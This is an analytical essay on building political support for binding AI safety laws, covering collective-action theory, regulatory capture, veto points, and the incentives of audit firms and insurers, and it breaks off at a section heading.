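# Building political constituencies that support binding AI safety rules

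## Why a popular safety rule still needs organised backers

Companies that build advanced AI systems take many safety measures voluntarily. A company may publish a safety policy or let outsiders test a model before release, and later stop doing either. A binding rule, by contrast, has legal force and a penalty for breaking it. Legislatures make such rules, and legislators pay most attention to people who can help or hurt them at the next election. A safety rule's chance of becoming law therefore depends a good deal on whether it has a constituency, meaning a group that shares a stake in a policy and is organised enough to make politicians take notice.

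Some potential members of that constituency stand to make or save money. Insurers would pay fewer claims if AI systems caused fewer accidents. Audit firms would get work independently checking developers against a stated standard and reporting their findings. Evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, would also get work. Even some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may gain if they already meet the standard and their rivals do not. Economists use the word rent for the income a party gets, beyond what competition would give, because a rule favours it. The pursuit of rents can lead to regulatory capture, a danger the economist George Stigler made famous, in which private interests bend a rule or regulator to serve themselves against the public interest.

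Few binding rules covered frontier developers in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, and requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Companies that don't comply can be fined. In the United States, the rules come from the states. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group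 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the version introduced in July would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Such preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, remains in dispute. The bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, now proposes letting stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to her changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) was published.

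### Olson on groups that fail to act

A rule can be popular and still have almost nobody working for it. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act together to further it. A safety law is what Olson called a collective good, a benefit that every member of a group receives whether or not they helped to provide it. Someone who spends a year lobbying for the law gets the same protection as a neighbour who did nothing, so a self-interested person has reason to leave the work to others. If everyone reasons this way, nobody does the work, even if they all want the law.

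The reasoning has a simple form. Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, C what it costs to obtain, and F one member's share of the gain. That member will pay the entire cost alone if F × V is greater than C. Olson sorted groups accordingly:

- In a "privileged" group, at least one member passes this test, so someone will probably act without any organisation at all.
- In an "intermediate" group, no member passes it, but each is large enough for the others to notice when it fails to contribute. The members may strike a bargain or they may not, and Olson thought the outcome indeterminate.
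- In a "latent" group, the members are so many that no single contribution makes a visible difference. Such a group gets nothing unless somebody coerces its members or offers them a separate reward for joining in.

Larger groups are also harder to organise, since someone has to find the members, bargain with them and run an office. Groups can overcome this by offering members rewards separate from their shared goal. Olson's best-known case is the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors with help against malpractice suits and a technical journal, and drew its lobbying strength from the resulting membership. Industries seldom need such rewards because most contain few firms. Of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry that Olson cites, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

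Later counts of lobbyists fit this pattern. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter by the Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron, draws on a 2006 directory of 13,776 organised interests in Washington. Corporations, trade associations and professional associations made up about 52% of them, and public interest groups 4%, though these shares don't measure which groups win. Olson also conceded that his theory explains little about philanthropic and religious bodies, whose members act from conviction. That limit matters for AI because many people who campaign for safety rules fear a catastrophe and expect no return. They can found an advocacy group, but their conviction alone doesn't give it members in every congressional district.

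### Where an AI safety rule falls in Wilson's table

Olson's argument concerns one group at a time. A proposed law affects at least two, those who would benefit and those who would bear the costs, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson asked what happens when benefits and costs are spread differently. An interest is concentrated when a few parties each have a large stake, and diffuse when very many each have a small one. Wilson set out the idea most fully in the concluding chapter of a 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he had sent students into government agencies to test theories of capture that he thought misguided. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated or diffuse, which gives four kinds of politics. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) lists their names, and the examples below follow Cameron.

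| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: workplace safety, with unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: subsidies for sugar growers | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security in 1935 |

A rule that makes a handful of frontier developers test their models before release seems to belong in the top right cell. The developers bear the direct cost, and the whole public shares the benefit. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because passing such a law usually takes an exceptionally determined politician or campaigner.

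Timing makes the position worse, because rules aimed at future AI systems impose burdens immediately but bring benefits only later, and only if the danger would otherwise have materialised (Leicht, 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*). Leicht thought that early attempts at such rules, including California's failed bill SB 1047, had left behind an organised opposition that would assemble more quickly next time.

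In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan and published 10,068 of them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the whole set. The technology industry mostly wanted light regulation and federal preemption, while civil society groups asked for risk mitigation and accountability. Few companies advocated for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception. The automated sorting was rough (two models agreed on a commenter's outlook about 85% of the time), but the close reading gave similar results.

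Sceptics of AI regulation would classify the rule as client politics, in the same cell as the sugar subsidy. They would argue that it hurts everyone who would have used AI, not only five or six companies, because it makes AI slower and more expensive, and that the sure winners are the consultants and auditors whom the rule keeps in business. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has estimated the diffuse cost of state AI laws, saying that preempting them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every sort, so it is weak evidence of what a narrow duty on frontier developers would cost. The objection is still fair in principle, and whether it holds for a particular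 rule depends on how many companies the rule reaches, how long it delays their products, and how much harm it prevents.

Cameron objects to the table, arguing that whoever drafts a law can change how its costs and benefits are spread. He prefers to sort issues by whether supporters and opponents are organised. He advises people stuck in entrepreneurial politics to move the issue into the top left cell by organising the beneficiaries. Representative Henry Waxman did this in the 1980s for people with rare diseases, who had few means of pressing for drugs that companies found unprofitable to develop. After the patients organised, Congress passed subsidies for such drugs.

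### An invented example

Suppose Congress is considering a rule that would cost five developers $100 million each. It would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 130 million households, or about $15 per household. Ten audit firms would each earn $3 million in profit from the work. The rule is clearly worth having on these invented figures, since it prevents four times as much harm as it costs the developers.

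Lobbying rarely decides outright whether a law passes, so what a party would pay for it depends on how much it shifts the odds. Changing the chance of passage by five percentage points is worth 5% of what the party stands to gain or lose.

| | Developers | Audit firms | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 10 | 130 million |
| Stake of each in the rule | lose $100 million | gain $3 million | gain about $15 |
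| Value to each of a five-point change | $5 million | $150,000 | $0.77 |
| Value to the whole group | $25 million | $1.5 million | $100 million |

The households together have by far the most at stake, though each one individually has the least. Now suppose that a $1 million lobbying campaign can move the odds by five percentage points in either direction. Any one developer would pay for it alone and come out $4 million ahead, so the developers are a privileged group in Olson's sense. The households could cover the bill with less than one cent each, but no household has a reason to contribute, and collecting the contributions would cost more than they would bring in.

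The audit firms fall in between. No single firm will spend $1 million to gain $150,000, but if all ten split the cost, each pays $100,000 and comes out $50,000 ahead. If three firms refuse to pay, the other seven can still gain by paying about $143,000 each. If a fourth refuses, the remaining six would each have to pay about $167,000, more than they would gain, and the campaign would collapse. A trade association that already meets for other purposes would make it much easier for the firms to agree to split the cost.

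The rule gives audit firms a reason to organise in its support. Without them, its only backers would be households, which have almost no reason to organise, so such allies are worth seeking. But the audit firms are far weaker than the opposition. Each developer has 33 times as much at stake as each audit firm, and the developers together could rationally spend nearly 17 times as much as the auditors. No plausible number of audit firms could close that gap alone. The calculation also treats all five developers as equal losers, which overstates their unity if one of them already does the testing that the rule demands.

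The example also shows why an ally's enthusiasm is poor evidence that a rule is good. If the rule prevented $300 million of harm instead of $2 billion, it would cost the developers $200 million more than it saved the public. The audit firms would still earn their $30 million, so they would lobby for it just as hard.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, follows Olson in advising anyone predicting a political outcome to weigh the interest groups on each side and pay less attention to opinion polls. Among the things that give a group weight, he lists money, the number of votes it can deliver, where those votes are, and how much sympathy it commands. Audit firms can deliver few votes, but the wider public has many, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Politicians sometimes respond to an unorganised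 public because they expect it to start paying attention before the next election, though Cameron warns that its attention soon wanders and that opponents can often win just by delaying.

### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

Procedure also favours the opponents. A federal bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in the House of Representatives, get through a Senate committee, win the 60 of 100 Senate votes that most bills need to end debate, and avoid a presidential veto. Two-thirds of both chambers can override a veto, but they seldom do. Political scientists call each stage a veto point because failure at any one is enough to stop the bill, so opponents need only one committee chair or 41 senators. If a bill had an independent 80% chance of passing each of five stages, it would become law only 33% of the time. Cameron reports that when the sociologist Paul Burstein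 followed a random sample of proposals before the 1989–90 Congress, most of them failed.

This obstacle remains after the November 2026 midterms. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. Even if every Democrat supported a safety bill, ending debate in the Senate would require four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members.

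State legislatures have veto points too. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the White House then wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in that chamber. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

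Veto points favour existing law rather than industry as such, and where states have acted, existing law means their safety rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later, shorter attempt, which Obernolte and Trahan drafted before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the past year's main moves to override the states (an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement) is a statute. Companies that want preemption now face the same 60-vote threshold as campaigners who want a federal safety law.

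The procedure that makes a rule hard to pass also gives it some protection once it has passed. Callander makes this point about regulators: once Congress has set up an independent agency for AI, the filibuster (the use of the Senate's 60-vote threshold to stop a bill) helps to shield it from later political pressure. The rule may also gain defenders through policy feedback, in which a policy, once in force, changes who is organised and what they want, and so changes later politics. If a law requires audits, audit firms that hardly existed before it will have staff, clients and a lobbyist a few years afterwards. They will defend a wasteful audit requirement as readily as a useful one, and its opponents will then need 60 votes to repeal it.

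## Check whether an ally's support amounts to regulatory capture

Audit firms that would lobby as hard for a wasteful rule as for a useful one are awkward allies, because opponents will call their support regulatory capture and will sometimes be right. Campaigners should find out whether the charge is true early, while they can still change the bill or turn down the help. In political argument, "capture" often means only that somebody stands to profit. That definition would disqualify nearly every business ally a safety campaign could have, so the check needs a more careful one.

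### Stigler on who regulation serves

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. A common view at the time was that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and that rules which hurt the public are occasional lapses. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

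The state can compel people, which no private party can do. Stigler listed four things that industries ask it for: cash subsidies, limits on new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and fixed prices. He thought established firms would usually prefer limits on rivals to cash, because they would have to share the cash with every newcomer. His example was the US quotas on oil imports. He estimated that they cost the country $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if new refiners could not have claimed a share.

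Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

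Stigler also examined state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s. These limits had a respectable public purpose, because heavy trucks damage roads, but trucks also take freight from railroads. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states and found them looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station, and so did not compete with the railway, could carry 14,000. Protecting roads cannot explain that difference, since serving a second station does not make a truck more damaging. The states had a good reason to limit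 weights, but the railroads still influenced where the limits were set.

Stigler admitted that some of his evidence was weak. He expected large and urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier than others, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. He also found that politics does not always favour the biggest firms. The oil quotas gave the smallest refiners 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts his core argument but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

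His advice is relevant to anyone building a constituency. He thought it useless to preach to regulators who favoured an industry. Reformers had to change the political support for the agency and reward its regulators for something other than serving the industry.

### When self-interest becomes capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it isn't capture when a company successfully lobbies for a good rule, or when a legislature writes a bad rule without any help from industry.

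On this definition, self-interested support is not capture in itself. An audit firm that lobbies for a useful audit requirement, hoping to be hired, does not meet the first condition. Companies can also gain from rules that bind them. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a rule that places suitable duties on both companies can leave both better off, while a weak rule aimed mainly at the second can lead to less investment in safety than no rule at all. There is little real AI regulation to test the model against, but it illustrates why a company's profit from a rule is a poor sign that the rule is bad.

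Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 to learn how companies try to influence American AI policy. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what goals regulation should serve and what companies wanted from it, then showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

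Experts in 15 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which means steering the problems that policymakers discuss and the measurements they adopt. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, the selective release of information in nine, and the media and deference to high-status people in seven each. The full list has 15 channels, including one that directly concerns possible allies: companies may gain influence over the auditors and standards bodies that do a regulator's work. The counts show what the experts had noticed but don't measure how much any channel affected a law.

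Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than excessive ones, whereas the usual picture of capture is of incumbents seeking heavy regulation to keep rivals out. They spoke before any state had passed a frontier law, but other researchers share the worry. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent it from enforcing European data protection law. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted a pattern of corporate capture. A count drawn from articles can't show how each case changed the resulting policy.

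### Bootleggers, Baptists and the case against safety rules

The sceptics' best-known image comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about Baptists and bootleggers in the American South. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists could argue for the ban in public, which the bootleggers could not do, and it became law.

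The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and large AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from those bans. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that companies may share their fears, but thinks this makes no difference because the resulting rules still burden small firms more than large ones. For example, a hypothetical fixed compliance bill of $10 million would be 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year, but 20% for one that spends $50 million.

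R Street also argues that large companies might want such rules because they face intense competition. The technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Large companies already have lobbyists and understand the technology better than the legislators who write the rules. The people whom a rule would hurt most may not have started their companies yet, so they have nobody to speak for them and are what Olson would call a latent group. Warnings of catastrophe make it politically easy to support a rule that would otherwise look like a favour to big business. R Street would prefer competing private bodies to set the rules, because it thinks a body whose assurances proved worthless would lose customers.

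Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worries about different bootleggers: any established group that AI threatens. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California's SB 1047 was pending, he imagines that a state creates an agency to prevent AI catastrophes and no catastrophe comes. The agency's staff need something to do. Meanwhile, parents begin to use AI to teach their children at home, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' union asks legislators to act. The agency has no authority over schooling, but it does regulate the models the parents use. It finds fault with a developer's safety paperwork, perhaps sues, and receives more staff and wider powers from grateful legislators. A reader commented that having no agency could be worse, since legislators would respond to the first scandal with a broader law written in a panic.

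Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that capture need not involve corruption, because regulators of a highly technical industry tend to defer to the companies that understand it. He disagrees with R Street about how technology companies behave, saying they have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulation that would shut out competitors. He expects more pressure from people in education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, who might, for example, seek a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. Ball still wants safeguards for frontier AI, and proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that joined would receive protection from some lawsuits.

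In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, and that philosophical and legal writing on the field has paid this little attention. He describes capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This description applies to an audit association or a professional body as readily as to an AI developer.

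These critics show that companies would have a motive and an opportunity for regulatory capture. But R Street does not name an AI safety rule that has already shut out a rival, and the technology industry mostly asked for light regulation when the White House invited comments in 2025. Private bodies have also failed. Credit-rating agencies, which R Street offers as a model, took fees from the banks that issued mortgage securities and gave top grades to securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Even while the industry dislikes regulation, auditors, insurers and professional associations might support a needlessly heavy rule, because they don't build the models and could profit from it. A campaign that recruits those groups should take Ball's warning more seriously than one that relies on voters alone.

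### Five questions to ask about an ally

The following questions combine ideas from Stigler, Wei and colleagues, and the sceptics. They have no track record as a set, so they are better for finding problems than for calculating a score.

1. *Would the rule be defensible if the ally gained nothing?* Campaigners should leave the ally's profits and new jobs out of the argument and see whether the prevented harm still justifies the cost. The invented rule for five developers passes if it prevents $2 billion of harm and fails if it prevents $300 million.

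2. *Does the ally earn more when AI becomes safer, or only when there is more paperwork?* Suppose an insurer covers a possible loss of $100 million. It expects to pay out $2 million a year if the annual chance of the loss is 2%, and $1 million if the chance falls to 1%. It gains from the improvement, at least until competition forces its premiums down. An auditor that charges a flat fee earns the same whether or not the audit prevents anything. That doesn't make audits useless, but it makes the auditor a poor judge of how many are needed.

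3. *Who writes the standard?* The truck limits show how a sound purpose can end up with self-serving details. An ally may know more than anyone else about what is practical, and ought to give evidence. Somebody with no money at stake should make the decision and publish the reasons.

4. *Can new firms enter?* This applies to companies that want to build AI and also to those that want to audit or insure it. If a rule requires auditors to have ten years' experience of a market that is three years old, somebody has probably written it to exclude people.

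5. *Can outsiders see the results?* Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and auditors know more about their own diligence than the public does. Published findings allow academics, journalists and competitors to notice if an auditor never fails anyone.

If the question about public benefit has no adequate answer, the rule does not deserve support, whatever help an ally offers. Poor answers to the other questions usually point to a clause that the drafters can change, and the ally's reaction to the change helps show why it supported the bill. If an audit association backs a bill enthusiastically and then fights an amendment that would open audit work to new firms, campaigners have learned that it valued the bill's limits on competition.

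### A licence, an audit and an insurance requirement

The check for regulatory capture gives different results for three common proposals. Licensing would require a large developer to get government permission before training or releasing its most capable models. Compulsory audits would let it train and release them without permission, but it would have to admit auditors. Compulsory insurance would require it to hold cover for harm its models cause.

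| | Licence | Audit | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible without the ally's gain? | If the harm could not be undone after release | If audits find dangers that developers miss or hide | If developers could not pay for the harm they cause |
| What raises the ally's income? | For licensed developers, fewer rivals | For audit firms, more audits | For insurers, fewer claims or narrower cover |
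| Who writes the standard? | An agency that may rely on developers' experts | A government body, a standards body or the auditors themselves | Insurers, through the terms of their policies |
| Can new firms enter? | Only with permission | Yes, if the cost is modest and new auditors can qualify | Only if an insurer will cover them |
| Can outsiders see the results? | If the agency publishes its decisions | If the law requires publication | Seldom, unless the law requires disclosure |

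The licence needs the most scrutiny because it gives the state direct control over entry, the power that Stigler thought industries would seek. The risk of capture depends largely on what the licensing agency may consider. American transport regulators issued certificates of "convenience and necessity", so they could reject an applicant if they thought there were already enough carriers. An AI law could instead require the agency to license every applicant that meets a published safety standard, with no limit on the number of licences and a deadline for each decision.

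Ball warns that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will gradually cover smaller companies, because a model at the frontier today will soon be ordinary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that regulation could instead apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, exceeds a certain amount. A company spending $50 million a year would then be exempt until its spending passed the threshold. But a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt.

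Even a carefully drafted licensing rule is open to the kind of capture in Ball's story about the teachers' union. An agency that can refuse permission is an obvious target for every group that wants AI to advance more slowly. The statute can limit the agency to a short list of severe harms, but a later legislature can lengthen the list. Licensing is therefore hard to justify where a duty to test, report and submit to audit would prevent most of the same harm.

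An audit requirement does less to keep developers out, since it doesn't have to give anyone a veto over a model's release. The danger is more in the market for audits. Established audit firms may ask for accreditation rules that only they can meet, or for a standard so long that checking compliance takes hundreds of billable hours. Developers want a short standard and a friendly auditor, and they have influence over auditors when they choose and pay them. A bad audit law could serve both groups by requiring expensive audits that still give developers clean reports. Legislators can weaken developers' influence by pooling the payments or assigning the auditors.

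The public benefit of an audit also depends on what the auditor checks. One auditor might spend a month reading a developer's policies and certify that they exist, while another tests whether the developer's safeguards stop people from misusing its model. Both can call their work an audit and charge for it, so campaigners should push for the law to name the second kind of work explicitly.

Compulsory insurance gives the ally a better incentive than the other two designs, provided that the policy covers the losses that worry the public. If the policy excluded catastrophes, the developer would still meet the insurance requirement and the insurer would still profit from the premiums, but victims of the worst accidents would receive nothing from the policy. A law that requires insurance should therefore specify which losses the policy must cover and up to what amount.

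Compulsory insurance could also make it harder for new developers to enter the market. An insurer may charge a new developer a high price, or refuse to cover it, because it has no safety record. If every insurer refuses, the requirement works like a licence that private companies can withhold without having to explain why. R Street counts insurance among the private arrangements it prefers to regulation, and a sceptic of regulation could consistently welcome a voluntary insurance market while opposing a law that forces developers to buy cover. The argument for compulsion is that a developer that could not pay for a disaster has too little reason to insure against one.

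### Who decides what the public interest is?

All of this relies on some idea of the public interest, and a sceptic may object that advocates define it as whatever they already favour, so that "capture" just means lobbying they dislike. Interviews by Wei and colleagues give this objection some support. The experts they interviewed proposed 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, and some, such as innovation, can conflict with it. Wei and colleagues do not try to settle which outcomes count as capture. They also question the sincerity of companies that make the accusation when it suits them.

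People with different goals can still agree on much of the evidence. A supporter and an opponent of a licence can both count how many applicants the agency has refused. They can also both check whether they have access to the audit reports and, if they do, read them. Where values conflict, elected legislators should choose openly, and Ball himself says that weighing such interests is a job for legislatures.

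The questions also apply to people who oppose safety rules. A developer that lobbies against an audit has money at stake, just as an auditor does, and Wei and colleagues note that capture can result in no rules, or in poor federal rules that override state ones. Anyone who examines only the auditors' motives, or only the developers', will get a lopsided answer.

This reply does not settle the objection for rules that aim to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year, and the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by one in 4,000. An advocate might believe that it lowers the chance by one in 400, and a sceptic by one in 400,000. Both would expect many years to pass without a catastrophe, so experience will not soon prove either of them wrong. Campaigners' careers and funding also depend on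 the danger being real, which gives them their own interest in the higher estimate. They can ask someone with a much lower estimate to assess the bill, and prioritise the duties that both consider worth the cost. Cheap duties such as incident reporting are most likely to pass that test, and a licence is least likely to.

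## Recruit insurers: when they gain from safety rules and when they withdraw

Insurers have their own reasons to want mandatory incident reporting. They lose money when accidents happen, and they set prices from records of past losses. They also already deal with regulators in every state, because the states supervise American insurance. Car insurers once sued to save a federal safety rule and won in the Supreme Court. But when AI began to lead to lawsuits, many insurers asked regulators for permission to stop covering it. An organiser who wants insurers' help needs to understand why they responded so differently to AI.

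### What an insurer can gain, with or without a rule

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Cristian Trout (2026) gives reasons for insurers to reduce risk besides paying fewer claims. Lower risk lets them charge less and win customers, and large companies will pay for advice on preventing losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it.

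A binding safety rule could cut claims across the whole insurance market. Requiring developers to report incidents would also give insurers data for pricing, and making cover compulsory would bring them customers. But an insurer worried about AI can instead raise its premiums, ask legislators to limit what injured people can claim, or write an exclusion, a clause refusing to cover a kind of loss.

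| What would help the insurer | Does it need a safety rule? | Likely lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | Often | For safety rules, if it expects to stay in the market |
| Better data on losses | For incidents that companies would otherwise hide | For incident reporting |
| Compulsory cover | No | For an insurance requirement, with or without safety duties |
| An exclusion | No | Only to get the wording approved |
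| Higher premiums | No | Little |
| Limits on liability | No | For caps on damages |

Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100 million a year for AI mistakes under policies that never mention AI, and a proposed rule would cut that by 20%. The rule would save the insurer $20 million a year until competition forced it to pass the saving on to customers. If it kept the saving for one year, a $1 million lobbying campaign that raised the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points would have an expected return of $1 million, just enough to cover its cost. Rivals would get the same benefit without paying for the campaign. Excluding AI from its policies would save the insurer up to $100 million for little more than the cost of filing new wording with state regulators. Some customers might leave, but the insurer would lose little premium from the rest because it never charged them separately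 for AI.

In Olson's terms, the rule is a collective good for insurers, while the exclusion benefits whichever insurer adopts it. An insurer has more reason to lobby for the rule when the law or its customers oblige it to keep covering the risk rather than exclude it. The same is true when a few insurers dominate the market, since each then keeps a larger share of the benefit.

Limits on liability can help or hurt insurers. A cap on damages makes claims smaller and easier to predict, but nobody buys liability insurance against lawsuits that cannot succeed. The American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) concludes from research on that crisis that insurers need the law to be stable, or at least to change slowly. Insurers are therefore more likely to want predictable liability than none.

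### How fire and car insurers came to support binding rules

Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship in 1752 as a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, it encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers paid for Underwriters' Laboratories to study them, write standards and certify products. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they have a commercial reason to tell this history favourably.

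In 1896 fire underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, founded the National Fire Protection Association. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the association's codes gain legal force. The association drafts a model code, and state and local governments adopt it as law. Insurers then grade each community on how strictly it enforces the code and charge property owners more where enforcement is weak, which gives those owners a reason to complain to the council.

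Fire insurers had good reason to want public rules, because one careless owner could burn down the neighbours' houses, and an insurer that covered much of the street would have to pay for those too. These accounts do not measure how many fires the insurers prevented, but they explain how private standards became binding rules without a national vote.

Car insurers had even less chance of avoiding the risk, because selling car insurance meant paying for crashes. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. In 1959 insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which developed crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags.

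The airbag dispute also went to court. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation decided that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under President Reagan, the department's road safety agency revoked the requirement before it took effect. State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, sued along with an association of independent insurers, and car manufacturers took the other side. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not properly justified its decision and had not even considered requiring airbags alone. The Court sent the question back to the agency, and the department issued a new requirement in 1984.

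This is the most encouraging precedent for a safety campaign. The insurers had a concentrated interest, enough money to fight another powerful industry, and a legal argument that still applies when an agency revokes a rule without good reasons. Robert Kneuper and Bruce Yandle, the economist who described the bootleggers and Baptists, wrote one of the articles that Trout cites on the insurers' airbag lobbying.

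Trout and colleagues say the insurers' work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Seat belts, better roads and drink-driving laws also contributed, so the figure is weak evidence of the insurers' own effect. Insurance may also make people less careful because someone else will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard. A 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of it among insured drivers.

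### Cyber insurance, a warning from a similar market

The insurance industry often compares AI to cyber risk, a much less encouraging precedent. Insurers began to sell cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and low limits. Over about two decades, the market matured and insurers removed digital losses from ordinary business policies. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that the market had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, so a strict insurer risked losing customers to a lax one. They kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

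Some insurers made it harder for companies to learn from an attack. The lawyers they supplied kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, because those findings might become evidence of negligence. Trout points out that this can reduce the risk of a lawsuit while increasing the risk of harm.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, views cyber insurers more favorably. She credits their nervousness with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) a normal precaution. Trout also sees recent progress, because insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they broadly agree on which security measures to demand.

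Even on the favourable account, insurers took a long time to become useful, and legislation helped. Once the law required companies to disclose breaches, insurers had less to gain from hiding them and put more effort into preventing them. Campaigners for AI incident reporting can cite this as a case in which a binding rule came first and improved what insurers did.

### Trout's test of when insurance reduces harm

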